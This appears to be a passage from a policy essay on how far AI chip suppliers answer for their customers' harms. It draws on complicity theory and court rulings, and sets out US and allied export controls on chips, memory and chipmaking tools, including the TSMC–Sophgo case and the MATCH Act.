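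Much of the argument for governing AI through chips is only about prevention. Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip's owner can exclude others from using it, which shows that a supplier can refuse a customer. The conclusion that the supplier should refuse also requires a premise about what sellers owe to the people their customers might harm.

Even deciding who caused a harm can be difficult. Lawyers usually begin with the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the act in question. Suppose the group needs 10,000 chips and buys 5,000 from each of three distributors. Without any one distributor, the group would still have 10,000, so by this test none of the three caused the harm. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. He counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some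 set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Any two of the distributors supply enough chips, and each is necessary to the pair, so all three are causes.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called a wider version of this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about governments. So many officials contribute to a policy that nobody can easily say who should answer for it. Thompson preferred to judge officials one by one, according to what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which is unfair when subordinates acted without the leader's knowledge, and blaming everyone together, which ignores large differences in what each person did. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996, when software already came from large teams and several companies.

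AI supply chains involve many companies, separated by borders and trade secrets. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, describes an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company cannot see who else is in its chain. Nvidia knows which cloud providers it supplies but usually not who rents the chips from them. A cloud provider knows its tenants but may know nothing about those tenants' users. The horizon limits blame, since people generally aren't at fault for what they could not have known. But companies partly choose where their horizon lies, because they can require customers by contract to disclose more.

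David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus found something similar among individual engineers. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), they interviewed 27 people who build AI systems about the ethical tasks that guidelines commonly assign to developers. Many thought these tasks belonged to someone else, or that they had no power to carry them out. Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, dividing software into parts that work without knowledge of one another. An engineer who builds a general-purpose part has no particular use in mind and so sees little to be responsible for. The sample is small and consists of software people, but chip designers can reason the same way even more easily, because their product will run almost any program.

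*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) counts chip makers and cloud companies as "infrastructure providers" in the AI supply chain. It describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which the company that deploys a model blames its maker, and the maker blames the way the deployer integrated it. Contracts make this worse, because a dominant supplier can offer terms that disclaim responsibility and leave the customer no room to negotiate. The paper illustrates the argument with an invented healthcare example and doesn't measure how often companies shift blame this way.

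More usefully, they separate the things an injured person might want. Recourse halts the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention stops it from happening. Companies differ in which of these they can provide. A cloud provider can halt an attack that is running on its machines. A chip designer that sold the hardware last year mostly cannot, though it could pay compensation, and it could have prevented the attack by refusing the sale. So it makes sense to ask different things of companies at different stages of the supply chain, even when all of them contributed to the same harm.

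### Sharing in what others do

Complicity is one of the two main ways philosophers explain how one person can answer for another's act. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed behind. If people answer only for the difference they make, almost nobody answers for Dresden. Kutz therefore argues that a person who intentionally participates in a wrong that others do is accountable for what the group does together, whether or not that person's part made a difference. Participation means intending to do one's part in a joint act, so a seller's accountability depends largely on whether it is taking part in its customer's project or merely trading with the customer.

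Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), ask less of the accomplice's intentions. For them it is enough that someone voluntarily contributes to another's wrong and knows it, or should have known it. The contribution need only be one that could have proved essential. They put the considerations into a formula:

blame for complicity = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is how responsible the helper is for the contribution, which depends on how freely they acted and what they knew. B is how bad the main wrong is, C is how much the helper's act contributed to it, and S is how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody can put real numbers on these, but the formula still shows how they combine. Because R appears in both terms, someone who could not have known bears no blame, however much they contributed. A seller who knows but doesn't care has an S of zero,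 so the second term is zero and the first is unchanged.

Lepora and Goodin add that good reasons can outweigh blame of this kind. They studied aid workers in refugee camps after the 1994 Rwandan genocide. The workers' food and medicine kept alive both the refugees and the militias that had carried out the killings and now controlled the camps. An aid worker could be complicit and still be right to stay. A chip supplier might likewise argue that selling to a doubtful customer under strict conditions is better than leaving that customer to a seller that sets none.

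The second approach gives up the search for accomplices. Iris Marion Young developed her "social connection model" while thinking about sweatshops, in a 2006 article and in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Shoppers, retailers and factory owners can all follow accepted rules and still, between them, keep garment workers in misery. Young argues that everyone whose actions help to produce such an injustice shares a responsibility to change the arrangements that produce it. This responsibility looks forward and carries no blame, and people can discharge it only by acting together. How much each should do depends on four parameters:

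- Power: how much influence the person or organisation has over the process.
- Privilege: how much it benefits from the way things are.
- Interest: how much it stands to gain from change. Victims have the strongest interest and so share the responsibility.
- Collective ability: whether it belongs to a group that can already act together, such as a union or a trade association.

Nvidia scores high on power and, given its profit margins, on privilege. Collective ability is more complicated, because competition law discourages rival suppliers from agreeing on common safeguards. A government may have to organise their cooperation, or at least permit it.

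Young intended her model to supplement ordinary liability, so we can't use it to decide what to do about a seller who knowingly equips a criminal. It better fits harms without a culprit, such as the spread of dangerous capabilities through thousands of lawful sales. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's book, objects that the model leaves out blame. If a company has a responsibility to act this year and does nothing, then by next year it has failed, and it seems odd not to blame it for that. The objection looks right, at least for companies that understood what was expected of them and could do it.

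Companies more often cite the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie drafted and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not legally binding, but they set out an expected standard of conduct for three levels of involvement. A company that causes a harm should stop and help to remedy it. A company that contributes to a harm should end its contribution, use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm, and help with the remedy. A company is "directly linked" to a harm if it neither causes nor contributes to it, but its products or services connect it to the harm through a business relationship. It should still use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm, but need not pay for a remedy.

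Companies have an obvious reason to prefer being called "directly linked" to a harm rather than "contributing" to it. Ruggie wrote in 2017 that the levels of involvement lie on a continuum, and that a company's place on it depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known, and how good its precautions were. A supplier that learns of abuse and carries on as before can therefore go from being directly linked to contributing without selling anything new.

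### The case for holding a chip supplier responsible

With these accounts in hand, one can state the argument against a supplier that sells chips to the builder of a harmful capability:

1. The chips are necessary. Without them the buyer could not build the capability.
2. The supplier can foresee the harm.
3. The supplier could refuse the sale at an acceptable cost.
4. Anyone who can foresee that a sale will contribute to serious harm, and can refuse it at an acceptable cost, ought to refuse.

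It follows that a supplier who sells anyway deserves some of the blame. The fourth premise is modest by the standards of moral philosophy. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people must prevent serious harm, even harm they had no part in, whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable importance. The fourth premise requires only that sellers not contribute to harm. Most of the dispute is about the first three premises and whether they are enough.

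Suppliers usually argue that their chips aren't necessary because another seller would step in. Suppose a buyer with enough chips has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a buyer refused by one supplier has an 80% chance of finding equivalent chips elsewhere. Refusing the sale then lowers the chance of disaster from 10% to 8%. By this reasoning, the supplier is responsible for two percentage points of risk, which the sale's benefits to everyone else may outweigh.

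The strength of this defence depends on who offers it. A distributor can use it honestly if many others sell the same server. It is weaker for Nvidia, because Huawei's output is still small compared with Nvidia's, so a large buyer that Nvidia turns away will probably get fewer chips and get them later. The defence fails altogether for ASML, because it has no rival in EUV machines. Delay is also valuable in itself if hospitals use the time to repair their software.

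Kutz would reject the defence even where it is true, because he holds that participants are responsible for what they take part in, even if others would have replaced them. Jonathan Glover made a related point in 1975 with a story in which a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's bowl of beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit now makes a perceptible difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Similarly, if every supplier may excuse itself by pointing to the others, all of them are excused and the buyer still gets its chips. The story is a strong reply to the claim that a small share doesn't count, but a weaker one to a supplier whose refusal really would change nothing. Philosophers who judge acts by their consequences mostly side with that supplier.

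During a shortage, another buyer will also take the chips that Nvidia refuses to sell to one customer, so Nvidia loses little money by refusing. This supports the third premise. Refusing an entire country is more expensive, as Nvidia found in China. A supplier that refuses on suspicion will also sometimes turn away an innocent hospital or university, and a company that decides whose research may proceed has a power that nobody voted to give it. But a supplier can often do something milder, such as asking questions, shipping part of the order, writing conditions into the contract or reporting its suspicions to the authorities. The third premise is more plausible when it includes these milder steps.

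General-purpose chips differ from weapons most in how well a seller can foresee harm. People can use the same processor to search for new drugs, run a chatbot or write fraudulent emails. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is malicious and a seller has 50,000 customers. It should expect about five malicious ones, and the chance of having at least one is over 99%. The seller can therefore foresee that someone will misuse its chips without a reason to suspect any particular customer. If it refused everyone, it would turn away 9,999 innocent customers for each malicious one.

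Statistical foresight of this kind supports a duty to take precautions, as it does for carmakers, who know that some of their cars will kill people. But a seller is to blame for a misuse that gets past reasonable precautions only if it had evidence about that particular customer. A large order narrows the possibilities somewhat, since few people want 50,000 linked processors for anything but big AI models. Yet developers don't always know what abilities will emerge from training, so a supplier may foresee a powerful model and still have little idea what it will do.

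A final objection accepts all the premises but denies that they are enough to establish responsibility. Hart and Honoré argue in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that another person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal chain. If a shopkeeper sells a knife and the customer uses it to commit murder, the customer caused the death and the shopkeeper provided an opportunity. Four or five people making such choices may stand between a chip designer and a cyberattack.

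This is a serious objection to saying that the supplier legally caused the attack, but a poor one to saying that it deserves blame. People can share in wrongs that someone else freely commits, which is why we have the idea of complicity. Even Hart and Honoré recognise duties that exist to guard against other people's free acts, such as a house-sitter's duty to lock the door. Each further person in the chain still affects the supplier's blame, mainly by reducing what the supplier could know.

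### Three sellers of identical chips

To see how much a seller's responsibility depends on what it knows, imagine three companies that each sell 10,000 identical chips at the same price. Each customer is a front for a different criminal group that plans to attack hospitals and cannot get enough chips elsewhere.

The informed seller has read an email that describes its customer's plan. The careless seller has seen no such email, but its customer is a month-old company with no staff, and one phone call would have exposed it. The deceived seller investigated thoroughly and found a real business with a real data centre, whose forged documents would have fooled any investigator.

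The three made equal contributions to three equally bad attacks, and if contribution settled the matter they would be equally to blame. Few people will think so. All three also had the power to refuse, but the deceived seller could have used it to prevent its customer's attack only by refusing everyone, because it had no means of picking out the guilty customer. The ability to prevent a particular harm needs information as well as control over the goods. The accounts of responsibility sort the sellers as follows:

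| Account | Informed seller | Careless seller | Deceived seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutz | Accountable if it takes part in the plan; less clear if it only knows of it | Not a participant | Not a participant |
| Lepora and Goodin | Complicit | Complicit, to a lesser degree | Not complicit |
| Young | Shares responsibility for reform | Shares it equally | Shares it equally |
| UN Guiding Principles | Contributes to the harm | Probably contributes, since it should have known | Directly linked to the harm |

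Lepora and Goodin's formula comes closest to ordinary judgement. Suppose all three sales have the same B × C of 100 and no shared purpose. If R is 1 for the informed seller, 0.4 for the careless one and 0 for the deceived one, their scores are 100, 40 and 0. The 0.4 is invented, and all the disagreement about careless suppliers is over what that value should be.

If the careless seller's customer had instead wanted to model ocean currents, there would have been no attack, but the seller would have behaved just as badly. This suggests that the seller is at fault for not making the telephone call, and that an attack only determines what it must answer for afterwards. A regulator who wants sellers to make the call therefore has good reason to penalise those who don't, whether or not anything goes wrong.

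Excusing the careless seller because it didn't know would also give companies an incentive to avoid finding out. Lepora and Goodin remove this incentive by basing blame on what a person should have known as well, and US export rules reduce it by treating awareness of a high probability as knowledge. How much a seller should investigate is harder to settle, since no amount of checking would have helped the deceived seller.

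If that innocent seller discovers the fraud six months later, it can no longer recall the chips, but it can stop technical support, refuse further orders and tell the authorities. From then on, its actions should be judged as those of a supplier that knows about the fraud.

### What courts have decided about suppliers

Courts have sometimes severely punished sellers who knew how their product would be used. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the pesticide Zyklon B to Auschwitz. The product had a lawful use against lice, and SS guards did the killing. The court nonetheless convicted Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, of supplying it knowing how the SS would use it, and both men were hanged. It acquitted a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The court's legal adviser had told the judges that knowledge could not make Drosihn guilty unless he could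 have influenced or prevented the deliveries.

American judges have also considered what is being sold. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that sold a country doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than any honest practice could use. In 1940 it had cleared people who sold sugar and cans to illegal distillers. The justices explained that a seller of restricted goods has more reason to be suspicious than a seller of groceries. By that reasoning, a company selling export-controlled chips is in a position more like the morphine seller's, and has more reason to be suspicious than one selling gaming processors below the control thresholds, which are still fairly close to ordinary goods like sugar.

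Modern civil suits have gone much better for suppliers. The central decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and the family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They sued under a statute that makes people liable for aiding and abetting terrorism if they knowingly provide substantial assistance. The family alleged that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to remove it.

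The justices unanimously ruled for the companies. They held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The less substantial the help, the stronger the proof of guilty knowledge must be, and vice versa. The platforms had given the Islamic State no special treatment, and the plaintiffs did not allege that anyone had used the platforms to plan the attack. The justices warned that without such limits, ordinary merchants could become liable for any misuse of their goods. They also found no general duty to cut off customers who turn out to be criminals, and added that even if there were one, distant inaction would not amount to aiding and abetting.

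The opinion contrasts the platforms with Linda Hamilton, who for years helped her partner turn stolen goods into wealth that looked legitimate. She was not present when he killed a man during a burglary, but a court held her liable for the death because her help was so systematic that every burglary depended on it.

A chip company's position lies between these. Selling hardware is a positive act, unlike failing to delete accounts. But if the company sells on standard terms to anyone who pays, its relationship with a criminal customer is as indifferent as Twitter's was. The relationship is less indifferent when a supplier invests in a customer, guarantees its revenue or lends it engineers. Such ties make substantial assistance easier to prove, but the plaintiff would still have to show that the supplier knew about the wrong and culpably took part in it.

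The Supreme Court applied the same idea to manufacturers in 2025, after Mexico sued seven American gun makers and a distributor over weapons that reached its drug cartels. A 2005 law shields the gun industry from most suits over crimes committed with its products, but Mexico tried to use an exception by arguing that the makers had aided dealers who sold guns illegally. The justices ruled 9–0 that the complaint did not plausibly allege this, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. In SCOTUSblog's account of the opinion, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the complaint described "indifference" where the law requires "assistance". *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), from The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes her refusal to treat a manufacturer as an accomplice of every independent retailer it fails to stop from breaking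 the law.

Diverted chips follow a similar path, through distributors and resellers that the designer doesn't own. A designer that merely fails to police these companies would probably escape liability for aiding and abetting. But no statute shields chip makers as one does gun makers, so a plaintiff could try other claims, such as negligence, without needing an exception. Gun makers' protection also has limits, as the title of Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* indicates.

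Unlike the previous two cases, the case against Cisco involved a supplier accused of tailoring its product to the wrongdoing. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the American network company in 2011. Justice Sonia Sotomayor sets out their allegations in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). They say that Cisco's engineers in California designed parts of a surveillance system called Golden Shield specifically to identify Falun Gong members, that Cisco promised in its marketing in China to serve the campaign against them, and that the police used the results to arrest and torture people. Cisco has denied wrongdoing, and the case never reached trial, so no court has established the facts.

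A district court dismissed the suit in 2014. In 2023 an appeals court revived most of it, holding that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged knowing and substantial assistance (Wang, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Narrows Human Rights Litigation Options*). On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision, ruling six to three that courts may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring claims for violations of international law. One plaintiff, a US citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. Eight of the nine justices agreed that this law does not cover people who aid and abet torture.

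Cisco therefore won without the Court finding its conduct acceptable. The majority relied on the separation of powers, reasoning that Congress decides who may sue and that such suits risk interfering in foreign policy. Sotomayor notes that Cisco did not dispute that international law forbids aiding and abetting torture. A supplier can thus violate a recognised norm without being liable to its victims in an American court under these two statutes.

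The ruling also leaves open whether a supplier must intend the abuse or need only know of it, which is the question that matters most for the informed seller. Cisco had asked the justices to decide this, but the order reproduced in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026) limited the case to the other two questions. International practice is divided. The treaty that founded the International Criminal Court requires a purpose of facilitating the crime, whereas the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda required only knowledge. France's highest court also accepted knowledge as sufficient in 2021, in a case about the cement company Lafarge, which had paid armed groups in Syria to keep a factory open.

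In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026), David Scheffer criticises the ruling as an opening for American technology companies to assist repression in other countries. Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. His criticism is somewhat too strong, because other legal routes remain. Mondaq's *The End Of The ATS Road?* lists state law, foreign law and federal statutes on terrorism and human trafficking, each with its own limits. Congress could also create a new right to sue. For advanced chips it has instead relied on export licensing, which lets the government punish a seller but gives victims no right to sue.

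## Controls on chipmaking tools and factories

Export licensing is easiest to run where there are few sellers. BIS can't track every server, but it can deal directly with the one company that sells EUV machines, the three that make nearly all HBM, and TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips. Only one of these five companies, the HBM maker Micron, is American, so the US government claims that American law covers some goods made abroad and presses allied governments to pass similar rules.

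### How American law reaches a machine made abroad

The American claim rests on the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a product can need a US licence just because American technology, software or equipment helped to produce it. This applies even if a foreign company made the product entirely abroad, used no American parts and never shipped it through the United States.

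The rule has several versions, each for particular goods and buyers, but a seller works through roughly the same questions in all of them:

1. Is the product on the list for this version?
2. Did American technology help to make it? The answer is yes if the product came directly from American technology or software, or if an essential machine in the factory did.
3. Is the product going to a country or company that this version covers, and does the seller know that or have reason to know it?
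4. Has the US government exempted sellers in this country?

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI processor with a TPP above 4,800 and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan. TSMC's production line cannot run without machines from Applied Materials and KLA that American engineers developed. Because the processor is on the list, is made with American tools and is for a Chinese buyer, and no exemption applies, TSMC needs a licence from BIS, even though no American takes part in the sale. The US government first used the rule on a large scale in 2020, against Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

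In December 2024 BIS extended this reasoning to the machines themselves. Under its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the controls also cover a foreign tool if it contains a part, such as a chip, from a factory that uses American-derived equipment. Almost every modern machine contains a chip, and after studying supply-chain data, BIS concluded that one can presume any chip was made with at least one American-derived tool. If a Korean etching machine contains even one chip, the seller must therefore treat it as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. For these tools, BIS also removed the allowance that normally exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content, so a single American chip is enough to bring a tool under the controls.

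One version of the December rule covers a short list of the most sensitive tools, going to anyone in China. The other covers nearly all remaining chipmaking tools, but only when the buyer is one of certain companies on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations to which sales need a special licence. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* reports that BIS added 140 names to the list that day and marked 16 companies, some already listed, for this stricter treatment.

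Many governments consider this an overreach. States usually regulate what happens on their territory and what their own citizens and companies do, and an American etching machine in a supplier's factory is a weak connection to either. BIS replies that it already restricts the same tools when they ship from the United States, and that foreign versions that depend on American technology should face the same limits. This explains why Washington wants the rule, but it is a weaker reason for other countries to accept it. In practice, foreign companies mostly obey because BIS can cut them off from American parts, software and customers. A toolmaker that used no American technology would be outside the rule's legal reach and much less vulnerable to being cut off.

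### The limits on tools and memory

Since October 2022, BIS has restricted tools for making "advanced-node" chips, which for processors means roughly the 16/14-nanometre generation and newer. The nanometre figures are names for generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. Factories that make older chips for cars and appliances can still buy a lot of equipment. But the two kinds of factory use many of the same machines, so a toolmaker has to work out which kind its customer runs.

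BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that a seller must investigate before going ahead with a sale. It added eight in December 2024. In one, a factory that supposedly makes only older chips orders a machine designed for advanced ones. In another, a distributor with no factory orders a tool that the manufacturer normally installs itself. Others arise when a new customer employs the senior engineers of a company on the Entity List, or asks for a product that the seller once customised for such a company. Another is a passage that can carry wafers between an older factory and an advanced one, in which case the seller must treat the two buildings as one unless it can show otherwise.

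A toolmaker is likely to come across all these facts because its engineers install and maintain the machines. BIS relies on this in a special permission for listed factories that aren't yet making advanced chips. A supplier may sell them less sensitive equipment if it notifies BIS 45 days beforehand, reports the installation within 30 days and confirms every year that the machine is not producing advanced chips. If it learns otherwise, it must tell BIS within one business day. Only one factory owner qualified when the rule came out.

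The same rule placed HBM under control for the first time. BIS defines the controlled product by how much data a memory stack can move for its size:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (gigabytes per second) ÷ area (square millimetres)

A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a licence for export to China if its bandwidth divided by its area is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that it will refuse licences for Chinese companies. Because the limit is based on bandwidth per unit of area, a designer can't avoid it by using more stacks that are smaller and slower. A typical HBM3 stack moves about 819 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives about 7. According to BIS, every HBM stack in production when the control was introduced exceeded the limit.

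The control applies to HBM sold on its own. Once a packager has joined the memory to a processor, BIS looks at the processor's performance instead. Someone could therefore get around the control by attaching HBM to a cheap processor below the performance thresholds and letting the buyer remove the memory. SemiAnalysis described a trade of this kind in 2025.

Technical limits also go wrong when they are based on inaccurate figures. In December 2024 BIS redefined advanced DRAM partly by the area of a memory cell, with an upper limit of 0.0019 square micrometres. It had taken the figure from an industry roadmap, but the cells factories were making were larger. Six weeks later it raised the limit to 0.0026, which brought in factories that the first version had missed.

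### Dutch and Japanese rules

In October 2022 the United States restricted what its own toolmakers, including Applied Materials and Lam Research, could sell to Chinese factories, but the factories could still buy much of the restricted equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron. The United States therefore spent the following months negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan. Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. The Netherlands has required them since September 2023 for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water and are one step below EUV. A year later the Dutch government added two older models that the United States had been controlling under its own rules.

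In return, BIS mostly exempts sellers in the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries from the December 2024 tool rules. South Korea is not one of them, so the American rules apply directly to its toolmakers.

The allies' rules still differ on maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that the Netherlands and Japan let their companies, such as ASML, service machines already in Chinese factories, including machines they could no longer sell there. American toolmakers such as Lam may not service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips.

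### TSMC and the chips for Sophgo

A foundry's customer can lie about what a design is for. In October 2024, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC alerted the Commerce Department. It also halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, because the die matched one that Sophgo had ordered. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

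Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, cited US officials who put the number of dies at more than two million. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly three million. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. In April, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department's investigation of TSMC could end in a penalty of $1 billion or more.

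No public evidence shows that TSMC knew where the dies were going. But it knew that a company headquartered in China was ordering enormous numbers of large AI dies, and it had made an earlier Ascend chip for Huawei directly. Heim told Reuters that TSMC should not have made such chips for a Chinese company at all, given the risk that they would end up with Huawei. Whether TSMC was closer to a deceived seller or a careless one depends on what its engineers could have learned from the design, which they may not have been allowed to examine.

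The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) acknowledged this problem when it introduced its foundry due diligence rule in January 2025. It explained that contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that judging a chip's performance from the file is hard anyway. A customer can also take unpackaged dies elsewhere and have another company combine them into something more powerful. BIS had told foundries in 2023 to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but chips with fewer transistors can also exceed the performance threshold.

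### Presuming that a chip is controlled

The 2025 rule relies on facts that the foundry can check instead of the customer's word. BIS now presumes that any logic chip of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry always knows which process it is using, so it knows whether the presumption applies. Unless the presumption is overcome, the foundry or packager must follow the licensing rules for AI chips.

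One of the three ways to overcome it is for the chip to have a trusted designer. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and MediaTek, and accepts what they report about their own chips. It also recognises "authorised" designers. These are headquartered in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, have no parent in a restricted country, and let the foundry report on them to BIS every quarter. For authorised designers, the foundry fills in a questionnaire that covers, for example, whether the customer seems to be overpaying.

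Any other designer could rely on a low transistor count. The foundry could attest to the count if it packaged the chip itself outside China and other restricted countries, or one of 24 approved packagers, such as ASE and Amkor, could do so. BIS estimates the number of transistors on each die from its size:

transistor count ≈ transistors per square millimetre for the process × area of the die

The dies in a package must have fewer than 30 billion transistors in total, so splitting a large processor into several small ones doesn't avoid the limit. An H100 has 80 billion. The TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million transistors per square millimetre, so a die reaches 30 billion at about 134 square millimetres, somewhat larger than a typical phone processor. As transistors shrink, ordinary consumer chips would exceed a fixed limit, so the limit for packages without HBM rises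 to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

Transistor count is a crude measure of performance, and an approved designer could still lie. But a foundry can check the count without asking what the customer intends, and BIS expected the rule to add only 375 licence applications a year.

In November 2026 BIS closed the two transistor-count routes to designers that are in certain countries or have a parent company there, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The countries include China, Israel, several Gulf states, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Foundries and packagers also need a licence to ship a controlled chip to any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that these changes took effect on 19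 November, along with a control on data centres that rent computing to companies from restricted countries.

| Designer | January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On BIS's approved list | Presumption overcome | No change |
| Headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries | Overcome if the foundry reports to BIS | No change until the end of 2026 |
| Israeli or Singaporean, not approved | Overcome by a low transistor count | Approval or a licence needed |
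| Chinese | Overcome by a low transistor count | Licence needed; approval impossible |

For Chinese designers, this affects far more than AI chips. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor made by TSMC, has 19 billion transistors and could pass under the 2025 rule, but on the law firms' reading, TSMC would now need a licence to ship it.

Israel is the most awkward case. It is a close American partner with a large chip-design industry, but BIS lists it among countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and it is in neither group of friendly countries whose designers can be authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips that don't already have approval. Nvidia and Intel, which both design chips in Israel, are on the approved list. A small Israeli company with a modest chip and no connection to China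 has to apply for approval and wait, or have its foundry seek a licence.

Chip designers in friendlier countries also face a deadline, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer counts as authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days. If officials take longer than that to decide, the applicant loses its status even if it has done nothing wrong.

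### Cadence and Applied Materials

Deception sometimes comes from the supplier. On 28 July 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Cadence, one of the main suppliers of chip-design software, would plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Criminal and civil penalties totaled more than $140 million. Cadence had sold about $45 million of design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in February 2015 for its work on supercomputers thought to support nuclear weapons research.

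The sales went through an alias, the Central South CAD Center, and Cadence's staff in China knew who the real customer was. Three months after the listing, the head of sales there told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. Employees with an interest in the sales also hid the customer's identity from Cadence's export-compliance staff, whose job was to stop such sales. The law attributes the employees' knowledge to the company.

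BIS announced on 11 February 2026 that Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary would pay about $252 million for sending ion implanters to SMIC without a licence in 2021 and 2022. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020. Applied built the machines in Massachusetts, shipped them to South Korea for assembly and then sent them to China.

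Applied knew what it was selling, to whom and where the machines would go. According to BIS, it got the law wrong, because finishing a machine in South Korea did not free it from the licence requirement. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the machines' value of about $126 million, but it was less than 1% of Applied's annual revenue. More careful customer checks might have exposed Sophgo, but they would not have prevented this violation. A fine works better against Applied's kind of mistake, since the company had every fact it needed to comply.

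### The Match Act

On 2 April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (the Match Act) to close the gap between American and allied rules. It had not become law by early December, though its sponsors hoped to pass it as part of the annual defence bill.

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill's two main parts. The first would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China. The original bill also banned sales of tools for cryogenic etching, but lawmakers dropped that ban. The second would restrict sales and technical support to all factories owned by five Chinese companies: SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory maker YMTC. It would automatically cover any subsidiaries they set up later, which officials now have to assess one by one. ChinaTalk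 adds that the bill would stop any president from relaxing the existing tool controls without Congress.

Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, with an extension of up to 90 days in the Senate version. If talks failed, the Commerce Department would have to use the foreign direct product rule to impose the restrictions on foreign toolmakers. The exemptions the Netherlands and Japan negotiated would then be worth much less.

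Most of the argument is about servicing. Chinese factories bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and probably run over 300 of them, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would have little effect on them at first. But without ASML's maintenance, the share of Chinese factories' chips that work would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

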